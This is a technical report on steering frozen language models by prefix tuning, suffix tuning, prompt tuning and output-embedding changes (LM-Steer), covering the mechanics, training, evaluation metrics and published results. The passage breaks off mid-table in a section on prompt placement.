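# Steering language models cheaply: prefix tuning, suffix tuning and changes to output embeddings

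## What it means to steer a frozen language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The usual way to change that behaviour is to train the model further, which changes the weights. A method that takes fewer resources is to freeze the model, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small set of new numbers attached to it. Steering means moving the model's output toward a wanted quality. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolkit from IBM Research, defines steering more broadly as any lightweight and deliberate control of a model's behaviour, which includes written instructions.

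This report covers three methods that steer a language model while keeping its weights frozen. Prefix tuning places trained vectors before the input, and suffix tuning places them between the input and the answer. LM-Steer trains a matrix that transforms the vectors the model uses to score candidate next words. What each method can change depends on where it acts in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

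### From one token to the next

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's input embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, in a table. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. The model holds one vector, the hidden state, for each token position, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. The first transformer, built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had six layers in each of its two halves and vectors of 512 numbers. The LLaMA-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language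 Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Attention needs a closer look, because two of the three methods work through it. From each hidden state the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, explain the key as a label for its position and the value as the content to pass on, while the query represents the position that needs context. For position *i* the model takes the dot product of its query with every key, divides by a constant, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

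$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, and the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. The larger $\alpha_{ij}$ is, the more position *i* "attends to" position *j*. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The formula doesn't require $k_j$ and $v_j$ to come from a real token. Prefix tuning uses this by adding separately trained keys and values, which enter both sums in the same way as the others.

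After the last layer the model takes the hidden state at the final position; call it *c*. Every token *v* in the vocabulary has an output word embedding $e_v$, and the dot product $c \cdot e_v$ is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, in the notation of Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, the paper that introduced LM-Steer:

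$$P(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(c \cdot e_v)}{\sum_u \exp(c \cdot e_u)}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Raising the second logit by 1 makes the first two tie at 47 percent each, while the third drops to 6 percent even though its logit is unchanged. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some models, including the one by Vaswani and colleagues, use the same table for input and output embeddings, so a method that changes only the output side has to leave the input embeddings unchanged.

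### The causal mask and the key-value cache

A language model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens when it predicts the next one. The causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention scores of all later positions before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The hidden state at position *i* therefore depends only on tokens 1 to *i*, and only the last position has access to the entire input.

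The causal mask prevents later tokens from altering earlier hidden states, so the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same throughout generation. The software can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model fills the cache in a first pass over the prompt (prefill) and then produces one token per step (decode). At each decode step, it reads every stored key and value and adds a new entry at every layer.

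*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the size of the cache as $2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$ bytes, for *L* layers, *H* key-value heads of dimension *D*, *S* tokens and *b* bytes per number. A model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B needs about 320 KiB per token at 16-bit precision, or about 40 GiB for a context of 128,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic, ten trained positions at every layer of that model would take about 3.1 MiB.

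### Three places to attach trained numbers

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which introduced the method, arranges the input *x* and the answer *y* in the sequence [PREFIX; x; y]. Every later position can attend to the prefix, so the prefix can change how the model processes the input and what it writes afterwards.

"Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation" also describes the order [x; INFIX; y], which is suffix tuning under another name. The causal mask prevents the suffix from changing the hidden states of the input *x*, so it can influence only the output *y*. If the developer trains only the suffix's input embeddings, the suffix positions attend to *x*, so their hidden states vary with the input.

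A prefix has nothing before it, so its keys and values are the same in every request, and a serving system can cache one copy for many requests, as serving systems already do for shared written prompts. A developer who swaps one prefix for another can't reuse the cached keys and values of *x*, but can reuse them when swapping suffixes.

The third place to steer is the output, where LM-Steer replaces each word embedding $e_v$ with $e_v + \epsilon W e_v$. Here *W* is the trained matrix, and the steering value $\epsilon$ sets the direction and strength of the steering. Because this change comes after the last layer, it leaves the hidden states for a given text unchanged. It affects later hidden states only by changing which tokens the model picks.

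### Training only the added numbers

All three methods are trained the same way. The developer freezes the model's weights so that training doesn't change them, chooses a loss (a number that is low when the output is as wanted) and runs the model on training examples with the attachment in place. The training program then uses gradient descent to adjust the added numbers. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each added number would raise the loss, moves each one a small step the other way, and repeats this over many examples.

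Li and Liang's loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer *y*, summed over the tokens of *y* but not those of *x*. Han and colleagues instead maximise the probability of whole labelled texts, using the same model with steering value $+\epsilon$ for texts with the wanted style and $-\epsilon$ for texts with the unwanted one. More recently, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a preference loss, training on pairs of responses to the same instruction so that steering raises the probability of one response relative to the other.

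Freezing the weights saves only some of the training time in prefix tuning, because the gradient for the prefix still has to pass back through all the frozen layers. In Li and Liang's runs, a pass over 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and 0.3 hours with ordinary fine-tuning. LM-Steer's matrix comes after the last layer, so its gradient doesn't have to pass through the frozen layers.

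### Four yardsticks

Researchers compare these methods with four others. *Written prompting* puts instructions or worked examples into the context as ordinary text and trains nothing. *Full fine-tuning* updates every weight, producing a complete new copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* freezes the weight matrices and learns a low-rank addition to each, the product of two thin matrices, which the developer can later merge into the weights. *Activation steering* adds a vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to the hidden states while the model runs. In the version Miehling and colleagues demonstrate, the vector is the average difference between hidden states for examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not.

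Although prompting requires no training, it is a hard baseline to beat. In 2025, Wu and colleagues narrowed the gap between trained steering and prompting on Google's Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but prompting still worked better for bringing a given concept into the answer.

### What "alignment" covers in this work

Much of this work is called alignment, which in practice mostly means traits that a test can score: toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness, and refusal of harmful requests. Han and colleagues measure how toxic and how positive the continuations of short prompts are. The IBM toolkit's examples cover sycophancy, which is agreement with whatever view the user has stated, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. Sentiment has little to do with good behaviour, and Han and colleagues steer it in both directions by changing the sign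 of the steering value.

Steering in this sense is much narrower than alignment in the AI safety sense, which aims for a system whose goals people can trust in untested situations. A low toxicity score on ten thousand prompts is good evidence about how the model will respond to similar prompts, but very weak evidence about how it would act if given control of a computer and a week-long task.

### How researchers score the output

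The standard toxicity test is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, drew about 100,000 sentences from English web text, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The model continues the first half. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, then gives each continuation a score from 0 to 1, which one can read as the probability that it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and two numbers summarise them:

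- *average maximum toxicity* (or expected maximum toxicity): take the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average over prompts;
- *toxicity probability*: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Much of this research began with GPT-2, a model from 2019. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88.

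Both numbers describe worst cases, and both rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. If each continuation had an independent 2.6 percent chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 48 percent with 25 continuations but only 23 percent with ten. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses ten continuations of up to 512 tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with the older ones. Results vary somewhat even under nominally equal conditions. For GPT-2 at the same size, on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Han and colleagues report 0.527 and 0.520, so a difference of a few hundredths between two papers should carry little weight.

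Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers like this one overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity or is in African American English, partly because they rely on individual words. When three of the researchers rated samples by hand, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the classifier's scores for human text, but only 0.65 for text from GPT-2. A steered model could therefore improve its score by avoiding certain words and topics, even if what it expresses improves less.

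Steering can also reduce a model's fluency, accuracy or general skill, a loss called the capability cost. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a second model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 25 means that the second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Han and colleagues use a GPT-2 model as the second model, which presumably favours text of the kind GPT-2 writes. Lower perplexity counts as better, but dull and repetitive text also scores low, so researchers report diversity as well. Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 are the shares of distinct single words, pairs and triples in the output. For example, "The dog chased the cat" has four distinct words out of five, a Dist-1 of 0.8, and four distinct pairs out of four, a Dist-2 of 1. These fluency and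 diversity measures don't detect losses of accuracy or general skill, such as becoming worse at arithmetic.

### What "cheap" means, and for whom

Papers call these methods cheap in at least five senses, and a method can be cheap in one and dear in another.

The first sense is the number of trained parameters, usually a fraction of a percent of the model. Papers quote this figure most often, but it doesn't determine storage, training data or compute. Storage per behaviour can be smaller than the number of trained parameters suggests. Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was unstable, so they trained it through a large auxiliary network and kept only the prefix. Training data may be the scarcest resource when someone has to label each example by hand. Li and Liang tested their method on as few as 50 examples. Training compute depends, as described above, on how far back the gradient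 has to travel.

Finally, steering can add work for each generated token, which recurs for as long as the model is in use and can far outweigh the other requirements. PPLM, an early method, trains no new weights in the language model but recomputes adjustments to its hidden states during generation. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, it took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. A prefix adds a few entries to the cache that the model must read at every later step. LoRA adds no work once the developer has merged it into the weights, but merging is difficult when a server offers many different behaviours from one model.

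Access to the model limits these methods more than cost does. Training a prefix, a suffix or an LM-Steer matrix ordinarily requires the model's weights, because the gradient runs through at least part of the model. Using one afterwards requires software that accepts vectors where it would normally take words. A commercial service that takes text and returns text offers neither. Han and colleagues worked with GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama 2, which anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can still train these attachments itself, or let customers train them through its own systems. Li and Liang outline such an arrangement, in which each user has a separate prefix and a single frozen model answers requests from many users in one batch.

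## Prefix tuning: learned vectors before the input

Prefix tuning started as a way to teach a model a writing task with fewer resources than fine-tuning. In 2021, a developer who wanted a model to turn data tables into sentences would normally fine-tune a full copy of it for that one task. Written instructions were not yet a serious alternative for most models. In preliminary tests, Li and Liang found that instructions failed with GPT-2 and with BART, which has separate networks for reading and writing text, and worked only with the much larger GPT-3.

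A language model gives "Obama" a much higher probability when the word before it is "Barack". Li and Liang reasoned that the right context might similarly make even the smaller models carry out a whole task. Searching for that context among real words is hard because gradient descent works by making small changes, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. They therefore dropped the requirement that the context consist of words.

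### The algorithm

The developer first chooses how many prefix positions to place at the front of the sequence [PREFIX; x; y]. At an ordinary position, the frozen model computes its vectors from the token there and from everything to the left. A prefix position has no token, so the software copies its vectors from a trainable matrix $P_\theta$:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

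Here $z_i$ is the token at position *i*, $\phi$ stands for the frozen weights, and $h_i$ contains the vectors for that position at all layers, joined end to end. In GPT-2 these vectors are keys and values, so each row of $P_\theta$ has one key and one value for every layer. Keys and values are enough because later positions depend on earlier ones only through them.

In GPT-2 medium, each prefix position has a key and a value in each of the 24 layers. Each key or value has 1,024 numbers, so one position takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Li and Liang used five positions for two of their three table datasets, or 245,760 numbers, which is consistent with the 250,000 they report. For the third dataset they used ten positions, or about 500,000 numbers. The model has 345 million weights, so the prefix is roughly 0.1 percent of its size.

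Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, write out what happens inside an attention layer. With *m* prefix positions and *n* ordinary tokens, the output at position *i* becomes

$$\tilde{y}_i = \sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_{ip}\, (P_V)_p + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,m+j}\, v_j$$

where $(P_V)_p$ is the trained value at prefix position *p* and $v_j$ is the value of an ordinary token. The attention weights $\alpha$ still sum to one, so any weight on the prefix comes at the expense of the real tokens. The result then enters the hidden state, so deeper layers work on representations of the input that the prefix has already changed.

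To train the prefix, the developer needs pairs of inputs and correct answers. In Li and Liang's illustration, *x* is the line "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" and *y* is the sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." The quantity to maximise is the log-probability of the answer alone:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i \in Y} \log p_\phi(z_i \mid h_{<i})$$

Here *Y* is the set of answer positions. Fine-tuning maximises the same quantity but adjusts $\phi$ instead of $\theta$.

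### A temporary network that steadies training

When Li and Liang adjusted $P_\theta$ directly, the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and on the starting values, and the finished prefix performed slightly worse. The temporary network that solved this generates each row of the prefix from a shorter row:

$$P_\theta[i,:] = \mathrm{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:])$$

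The matrix $P'_\theta$ has one row per prefix position, like $P_\theta$, but its rows have only 512 numbers in the table experiments and 800 in the summarisation experiments. The MLP, a feed-forward network, expands each row to full length. Training adjusts the short rows and the network together. Afterwards the developer computes $P_\theta$ once, saves it and deletes $P'_\theta$ and the MLP. Training this way changes how gradient descent reaches a prefix, but the finished model runs exactly as it would with a prefix trained directly.

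The temporary network is much larger than the prefix. Even a single matrix that expands 512 numbers to 49,152 has 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the five-position prefix. This can make published parameter counts misleading. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of seven parameter-efficient training methods, lists 34 million trained parameters for prefix tuning on Llama 3 8B, compared with 15 million for LoRA. That model has 32 layers with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so the 32-position prefix that remains after training has only about 2.1 million parameters.

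Many developers now use prefix tuning through PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), a free library from the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's guide *Soft prompts* still describes the temporary network as part of prefix tuning, but according to the library's reference page, the network is off by default, so PEFT trains the keys and values directly. PEFT also differs from the 2021 design for models that, like BART, have separate reading and writing networks. Li and Liang gave each network a prefix, while PEFT adds one only to the writing network, which could hurt results, according to its documentation.

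### What the 2021 experiments found

Li and Liang tested table-to-text generation on three datasets. E2E has about 50,000 restaurant descriptions, WebNLG has 22,000 examples about entities such as monuments, and DART has 82,000 examples on open topics. They compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning, training only the top two layers, and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. The scores below are BLEU scores for GPT-2 medium. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with human-written answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

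| Method | E2E | WebNLG | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 68.2 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Top two layers only | 68.1 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| Adapters, 3% of parameters | 68.9 | 54.9 | 45.2 |
| Adapters, 0.1% of parameters | 66.3 | 50.2 | 42.4 |
| Prefix tuning, 0.1% of parameters | 69.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

Prefix tuning beat adapters of equal size by 4.1 points on average and roughly matched full fine-tuning on E2E and DART. Its large lead over fine-tuning on WebNLG came from five categories that don't occur in the training data. These make up half of the test set, and on them prefix tuning scored 45.6 and fine-tuning 27.7. On the other half, which covers categories that do occur in the training data, such as monuments, fine-tuning was slightly better, at 64.2 against 62.9.

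Li and Liang suggest that keeping the pretrained weights intact helps a model handle unfamiliar topics, although they call the reason an open question. Two of their results fit this explanation. The larger adapters, which also leave the original weights unchanged, scored even higher on the new categories, at 48.3. With GPT-2 large, fine-tuning improved to 43.1 against 47.7 for prefix tuning, so much of the gap on the smaller model came from how poorly fine-tuning worked on that model.

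The prefix did less well on summarisation. Li and Liang used BART on XSUM, a set of 225,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries, and scored the output with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Fine-tuning scored 37.25, a prefix with 2 percent of the model's parameters scored 36.05, and one with 0.1 percent scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that the articles are on average 17 times longer than the tables, that there are more training examples, and that summarising requires the model to pick out what matters. When they trained on general news and tested on sports articles, the prefix scored higher than fine-tuning, at 31.51 against 30.26.

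Prefix tuning also did better than fine-tuning when data was scarce. Li and Liang drew training sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, with five random draws of each size and two training runs per draw. In the table task, prefix tuning led fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the lead shrank as the training sets grew. When describing a coffee shop with an average customer rating, models fine-tuned on 100 or 200 examples wrote that the rating was low, while the prefix-tuned models reported it correctly.

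That example makes prefix tuning look slightly better than it is. Li and Liang found that, on unfamiliar topics, prefix-tuned models tended to omit facts and fine-tuned models tended to state false ones, but each made both kinds of mistake. When describing a cruise ship owned by the Italian company Costa Crociere, for example, the prefix-tuned model wrote that the ship belonged to a "Costa Rican tourist resort" in Genoa.

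### Prompt tuning: training only the input embeddings

A simpler version, prompt tuning, trains vectors only at the input embeddings, and the frozen model computes the activations in every layer above. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced it. If the input has *n* tokens with embeddings of dimension *e*, prompt tuning places a trained *p* × *e* matrix before the *n* × *e* matrix of input embeddings, and the model processes all *p* + *n* rows as usual. In the largest model in the paper's experiments, *e* is 4,096, so a prompt of five positions has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers.

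Prompt tuning is a restricted form of prefix tuning. As Gupta and colleagues put it, the keys and values at each layer must be ones the frozen model can compute from input embeddings, whereas prefix tuning can set them to anything. A written prompt is even more restricted, since each embedding must also match a real token.

Li and Liang had already tried the embedding-only version on E2E with GPT-2 medium. It scored 48.1 BLEU with one trained embedding and 62.2 with ten, compared with 69.7 for a full prefix. Twenty embeddings did no better than ten, so adding positions was not enough to close the gap.

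Lester and colleagues found that a larger model could close the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning. They tested five sizes of T5, a family of Google models with separate reading and writing networks, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning clearly trailed on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed with each increase in size. At 11 billion parameters, the largest size tested, prompt tuning matched even a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. It also beat written prompting by a wide margin. T5-Large with a trained prompt outscored GPT-3 with written examples, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger.

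Two features of this experiment limit how far the result applies to current chat models. SuperGLUE answers are mostly short labels such as "true" or "false", which are easier to elicit with a prompt than a paragraph of text. T5's encoder, the network that reads the input, also attends in both directions, so the hidden states at the prompt positions can change with the input. The causal mask prevents this in a left-to-right model.

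Lester and colleagues also had to adapt T5 before freezing it. T5 had originally learned to fill in gaps in text, not to continue a passage. With that version, several mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero. So they trained T5 on ordinary text continuation for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of its original training. They had to do this only once, since every prompt could then use the same model.

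Like prefix tuning in Li and Liang's experiments, prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. The models were trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions from other sources. On textbook questions, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. The differences on the other five test sets were below two points, and fine-tuning scored higher on two of them.

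The trained vectors are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens closest to each vector and found tight clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. For a task with many science questions, the closest tokens often included words like "science" and "technology", which suggests that the prompt partly works by setting a subject area.

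### Starting values and length

Because gradient descent improves a prefix in small steps, the starting point matters, especially with few examples. Li and Liang compared random starting values with the vectors that the frozen model computes for real words. With small training sets, random values gave low scores that varied a lot between runs. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked best, but unrelated words such as "elephant" also beat random values. Lester and colleagues got their best results by starting from the embeddings of the task's possible answers, but at 11 billion parameters the starting values no longer made a difference.

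Hugging Face's library offers three ways to initialize the prefix. The default is random values. A developer can instead set all the keys and values to zero, which disturbs the model less but still has some effect. A zero key has a dot product of 0 with every query, and since the exponential of 0 is 1, each prefix position still takes a share of the attention. The third option is to copy the keys and values of a real text into the prefix, so that training begins from a model that already behaves as if that text were in its input. The documentation recommends trying this first with a short neutral text such as "Question: ", and then with a longer written prompt for the task if that doesn't help. Gupta and colleagues do something similar with worked examples.

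More positions give the prefix more capacity, but they improve results only up to a point. Li and Liang's scores rose until about 10 positions for table-to-text and about 200 for summarisation, then fell slightly. Longer prefixes fitted the training data better and the test data worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting. In prompt tuning, most T5 models needed more than one position to do well, and going beyond 20 improved results only a little. The largest T5 model did well with a single trained vector.

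### Many prefixes on one model

Prefixes are most practical when one organisation needs many variants of a model. A full copy of the 11-billion-parameter T5 takes 42 GiB, while a five-position prompt for it takes 80 KiB at the same precision. The operator loads the model once and stores a prompt for each variant.

Prefix tuning also makes serving efficient. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply the same weight matrix with many inputs at once, so servers group requests into batches. Requests with different prefixes can share a batch because they use the same weights and differ only in the keys and values at the front. Li and Liang contrast this with personalised adapters, which give each user different layers in the middle of the network, so requests from different users can't simply be batched. They also had privacy in mind. If each prefix is trained on only one user's data,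 deleting it removes what the system learned from that user.

Lester and colleagues used the same property to combine several prompts for one task. They trained five prompts from different starting points, ran each question through the model as a batch of five, and took the majority answer. On SuperGLUE this raised the average score from 90.5 for a single prompt to 91.3, without having to store and run five models.

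Prefixes lengthen the context. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA, counts this as inference overhead that a merged LoRA avoids, but Li and Liang measured a negligible effect on speed.

### Prefix tuning in 2025 and 2026

LoRA has become the default for adapting language models. A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) labels it "Standard" and labels both prefix tuning and prompt tuning "Niche".

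In a benchmark, Belanec and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B separately on each of 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and code. The average score was 80.1 for LoRA, 50.0 for prompt tuning and 45.9 for prefix tuning. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the model scored 73.8 before this training and 7.5 after prefix tuning. In some cases the model gave the same answer to every question.

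These results are better evidence of how easily prefix training goes wrong than of what a prefix can do. Prefix tuning scored below the unmodified model on 20 of the 27 datasets, although a prefix with almost no effect would have kept the original scores. Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for every method, and they acknowledge that trained prompts would probably need separate tuning for each dataset. Li and Liang had used similar rates for prefixes, but Lester and colleagues trained their prompts at 0.3 with a different optimiser, so the prompt tuning result deserves particular caution. *PEFT-Factory* (2025) adds similar evidence from a smaller test with the same software. Prefix tuning on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 88.8 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the 8-billion model had scored 45.5, but it scored only 0.8 on a test of what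 pronouns refer to.

With more careful training, prefixes can compete with LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions to reasoning problems and tried prefixes of 1 to 1,024 positions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best prefix scored 41.92 percent, above both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The test has only 198 questions, so the standard error is about 3.5 points and a narrow lead would be weak evidence. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the same training left the prefix at the original model's 13 percent, while fine-tuning dropped to about 10. Their LoRA changed only the key and value projections, and one applied to more of the network might have done better.

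The clearest gain was over written examples. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a trained prefix on Llama 2 beat the best arrangement of examples in the prompt by 44.8 points. It also used 90 percent less computation, because the model did not have to process the examples with each question. The prefix needed 59 percent less training data than LoRA to reach 50 percent accuracy.

The advantage on unfamiliar inputs has reappeared with newer models. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) reports training Llama 3.1 8B in English and testing it in other languages. Prefix tuning beat a LoRA with the same number of parameters by up to 4 to 6 percent. The LoRA had to be small (rank 4) to match the prefix's size, so the result doesn't show that prefix tuning beats LoRA as people normally use it.

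*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), which describes a system that stores past experience as trained vectors, found that prefixes at every layer did worse overall than trained input embeddings, despite having more parameters. Li and Liang saw the reverse with GPT-2, as did Gupta and colleagues with Qwen, so the choice between the two methods depends on the task and the training setup.

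*How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) describes the underlying problem with prefix tuning as a trade-off between the prefix's influence and fidelity to the input, which arises because attention weights must sum to one. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by moving the trained component out of the attention computation.

Some recent methods use a prefix to hold information about a single case, whereas the original method had one prefix per task. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a key-value cache to stand in for a long document, so that the model can answer questions about it without processing the full text each time. *SynEHR* (2026), which generates artificial medical records, uses a trained module to compute a prefix from each patient's history.

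In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model turns a task description into a prefix for another model. This method gave exactly correct answers 50.4 percent of the time. Generating a LoRA of the same size instead raised the figure to 56.5 percent, and a larger LoRA reached 65.7 percent, so the researchers made LoRA the default.

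## Suffix tuning: learned vectors after the input

Suffix tuning places trained vectors after the input *x* and before the answer *y*, in the order [x; SUFFIX; y]. It has no founding paper, and researchers have tried the idea several times under different names. Li and Liang tested an "infix" as a variant of prefix tuning. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023) describes a trained "postfix", which is a borderline case because it comes after the system message (the operator's standing instructions) but before the user's question. Akar (2026) trains a "soft suffix" in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich.

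### How to train a suffix

The simpler version trains the suffix at the input embeddings. It is prompt tuning, except that the trained vectors go between the embeddings of *x* and those of *y* instead of before *x*. The loss and the training steps are the same as for a prefix.

The model predicts the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last suffix position. In a chat model, the markers that open the model's turn usually come after the suffix, so the model predicts that token from the hidden state at the last marker instead.

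The other version trains a separate key and value for each suffix position at every layer, as prefix tuning does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains that with a prefix, the model never computes hidden states at the trained positions, so these positions have no queries. A prefix works without them, but a suffix of this kind has no final hidden state from which the model could predict the first answer token. A real token, such as a colon, therefore has to follow the suffix to provide that hidden state.

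### What the causal mask permits

Because of the causal mask, the vectors at each position depend only on the token there and on the positions to its left. A prefix *P* is to the left of every input token $x_i$, while a suffix *S* is to the left of none, so only the prefix can enter into their hidden states:

$$\text{suffix: } h_{x_i} = f(x_1, \dots, x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{prefix: } h_{x_i} = f(P, x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

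For example, the input might be the two-word review "Good film", with one trained position added and a colon at the end, from which the model predicts the answer "positive". With a prefix, the order is *P*, "Good", "film", colon. With a suffix, it is "Good", "film", *S*, colon. The table lists what the vectors at each position can depend on.

| Position | With a prefix | With a suffix trained at the input embeddings | With a suffix trained at every layer |
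|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | *P*, "Good" | "Good" | "Good" |
| "film" | *P*, "Good", "film" | "Good", "film" | "Good", "film" |
| Trained position | *P* | "Good", "film", *S* | *S* |
| Colon | all four | all four | all four |

The two kinds of suffix differ in the third row. A suffix trained at the input embeddings attends to "Good" and "film", so its keys and values will differ between a good review and a bad one, and it can pass information from the input to the answer. If the developer instead trains the keys and values at every layer, they are the same for every review. The suffix's effect can still vary, because the colon's query depends on the review and determines how much attention the suffix gets.

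### One document, many behaviours

A server can switch suffixes and keep the cached input, but a new prefix forces it to process the input again. Suppose a law firm has trained vectors for ten different outputs from a 100,000-token contract, such as a summary, a list of deadlines and a plain-language version. With ten prefixes, the model has to process the contract ten times, or a million positions in total. With ten suffixes of 20 vectors each, it processes the contract once and adds only 200 suffix positions. A model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B needs 320 KiB of cache per token, so the contract's cache takes about 30 GiB and each suffix adds about 6 MiB.

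For one behaviour and many short inputs, a prefix takes slightly less compute than a suffix trained at the input embeddings, because the model has to process the suffix again for each request. Still, 20 extra positions add little to a pass over several hundred tokens.

### Does the placement matter in practice?

Li and Liang found that a prefix works slightly better than an infix, which they attribute to the prefix influencing more positions. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the prefix scored 69.7 BLEU, while infixes of one, ten and twenty positions scored 67.9, 67.2 and 66.7.

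Training at every layer affected the score much more than placement did. Ten trained embeddings in front of the input scored 62.2, which was 5.7 points below a single infix position with its own keys and values at every layer. The decline with longer infixes may not be meaningful, since another measure, ROUGE-L, rose from 69.4 to 70.0 over the same lengths. The infix's keys and values were also fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well a suffix that can respond to the input would have done.

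On semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal command, *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) reports almost no difference between suffixes and prefixes. Suffixes of 5 and 30 positions both produced exactly the right output in about 82.1 percent of cases, less than half a percentage point below prefixes of the same length. Splitting the vectors between both ends raised accuracy by 0.11 points with 5 positions and 0.80 with 30. The model has a separate encoder that attends in both directions. The attention formula predicts a tie in such an encoder, because attention sums over all positions, and a fixed key and value contribute the same amount before the input as after it unless the model marks their position.

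#### Tests with T5

In *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?*, Mao, Middleton and Niranjan (2023) tested prompt placement on five tasks. Three have a single text, which the model classifies by sentiment (SST-2 and CR) or question type (TREC). The other two have a pair of texts, and the model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) or answers a yes-or-no question about a passage (BoolQ). They trained soft prompts at the input embeddings of two frozen T5 models, with 16 to 128 examples per answer category, and averaged the results over five random training sets.

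The trained vectors can be arranged in three ways around one text (before it, after it or on both sides) and in seven ways around two texts. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst arrangements.

| Task | T5-Large, 16 examples | T5-Large, 128 examples | T5-XL, 16 examples | T5-XL, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| CR | 26.4 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 0.5 |
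| TREC | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
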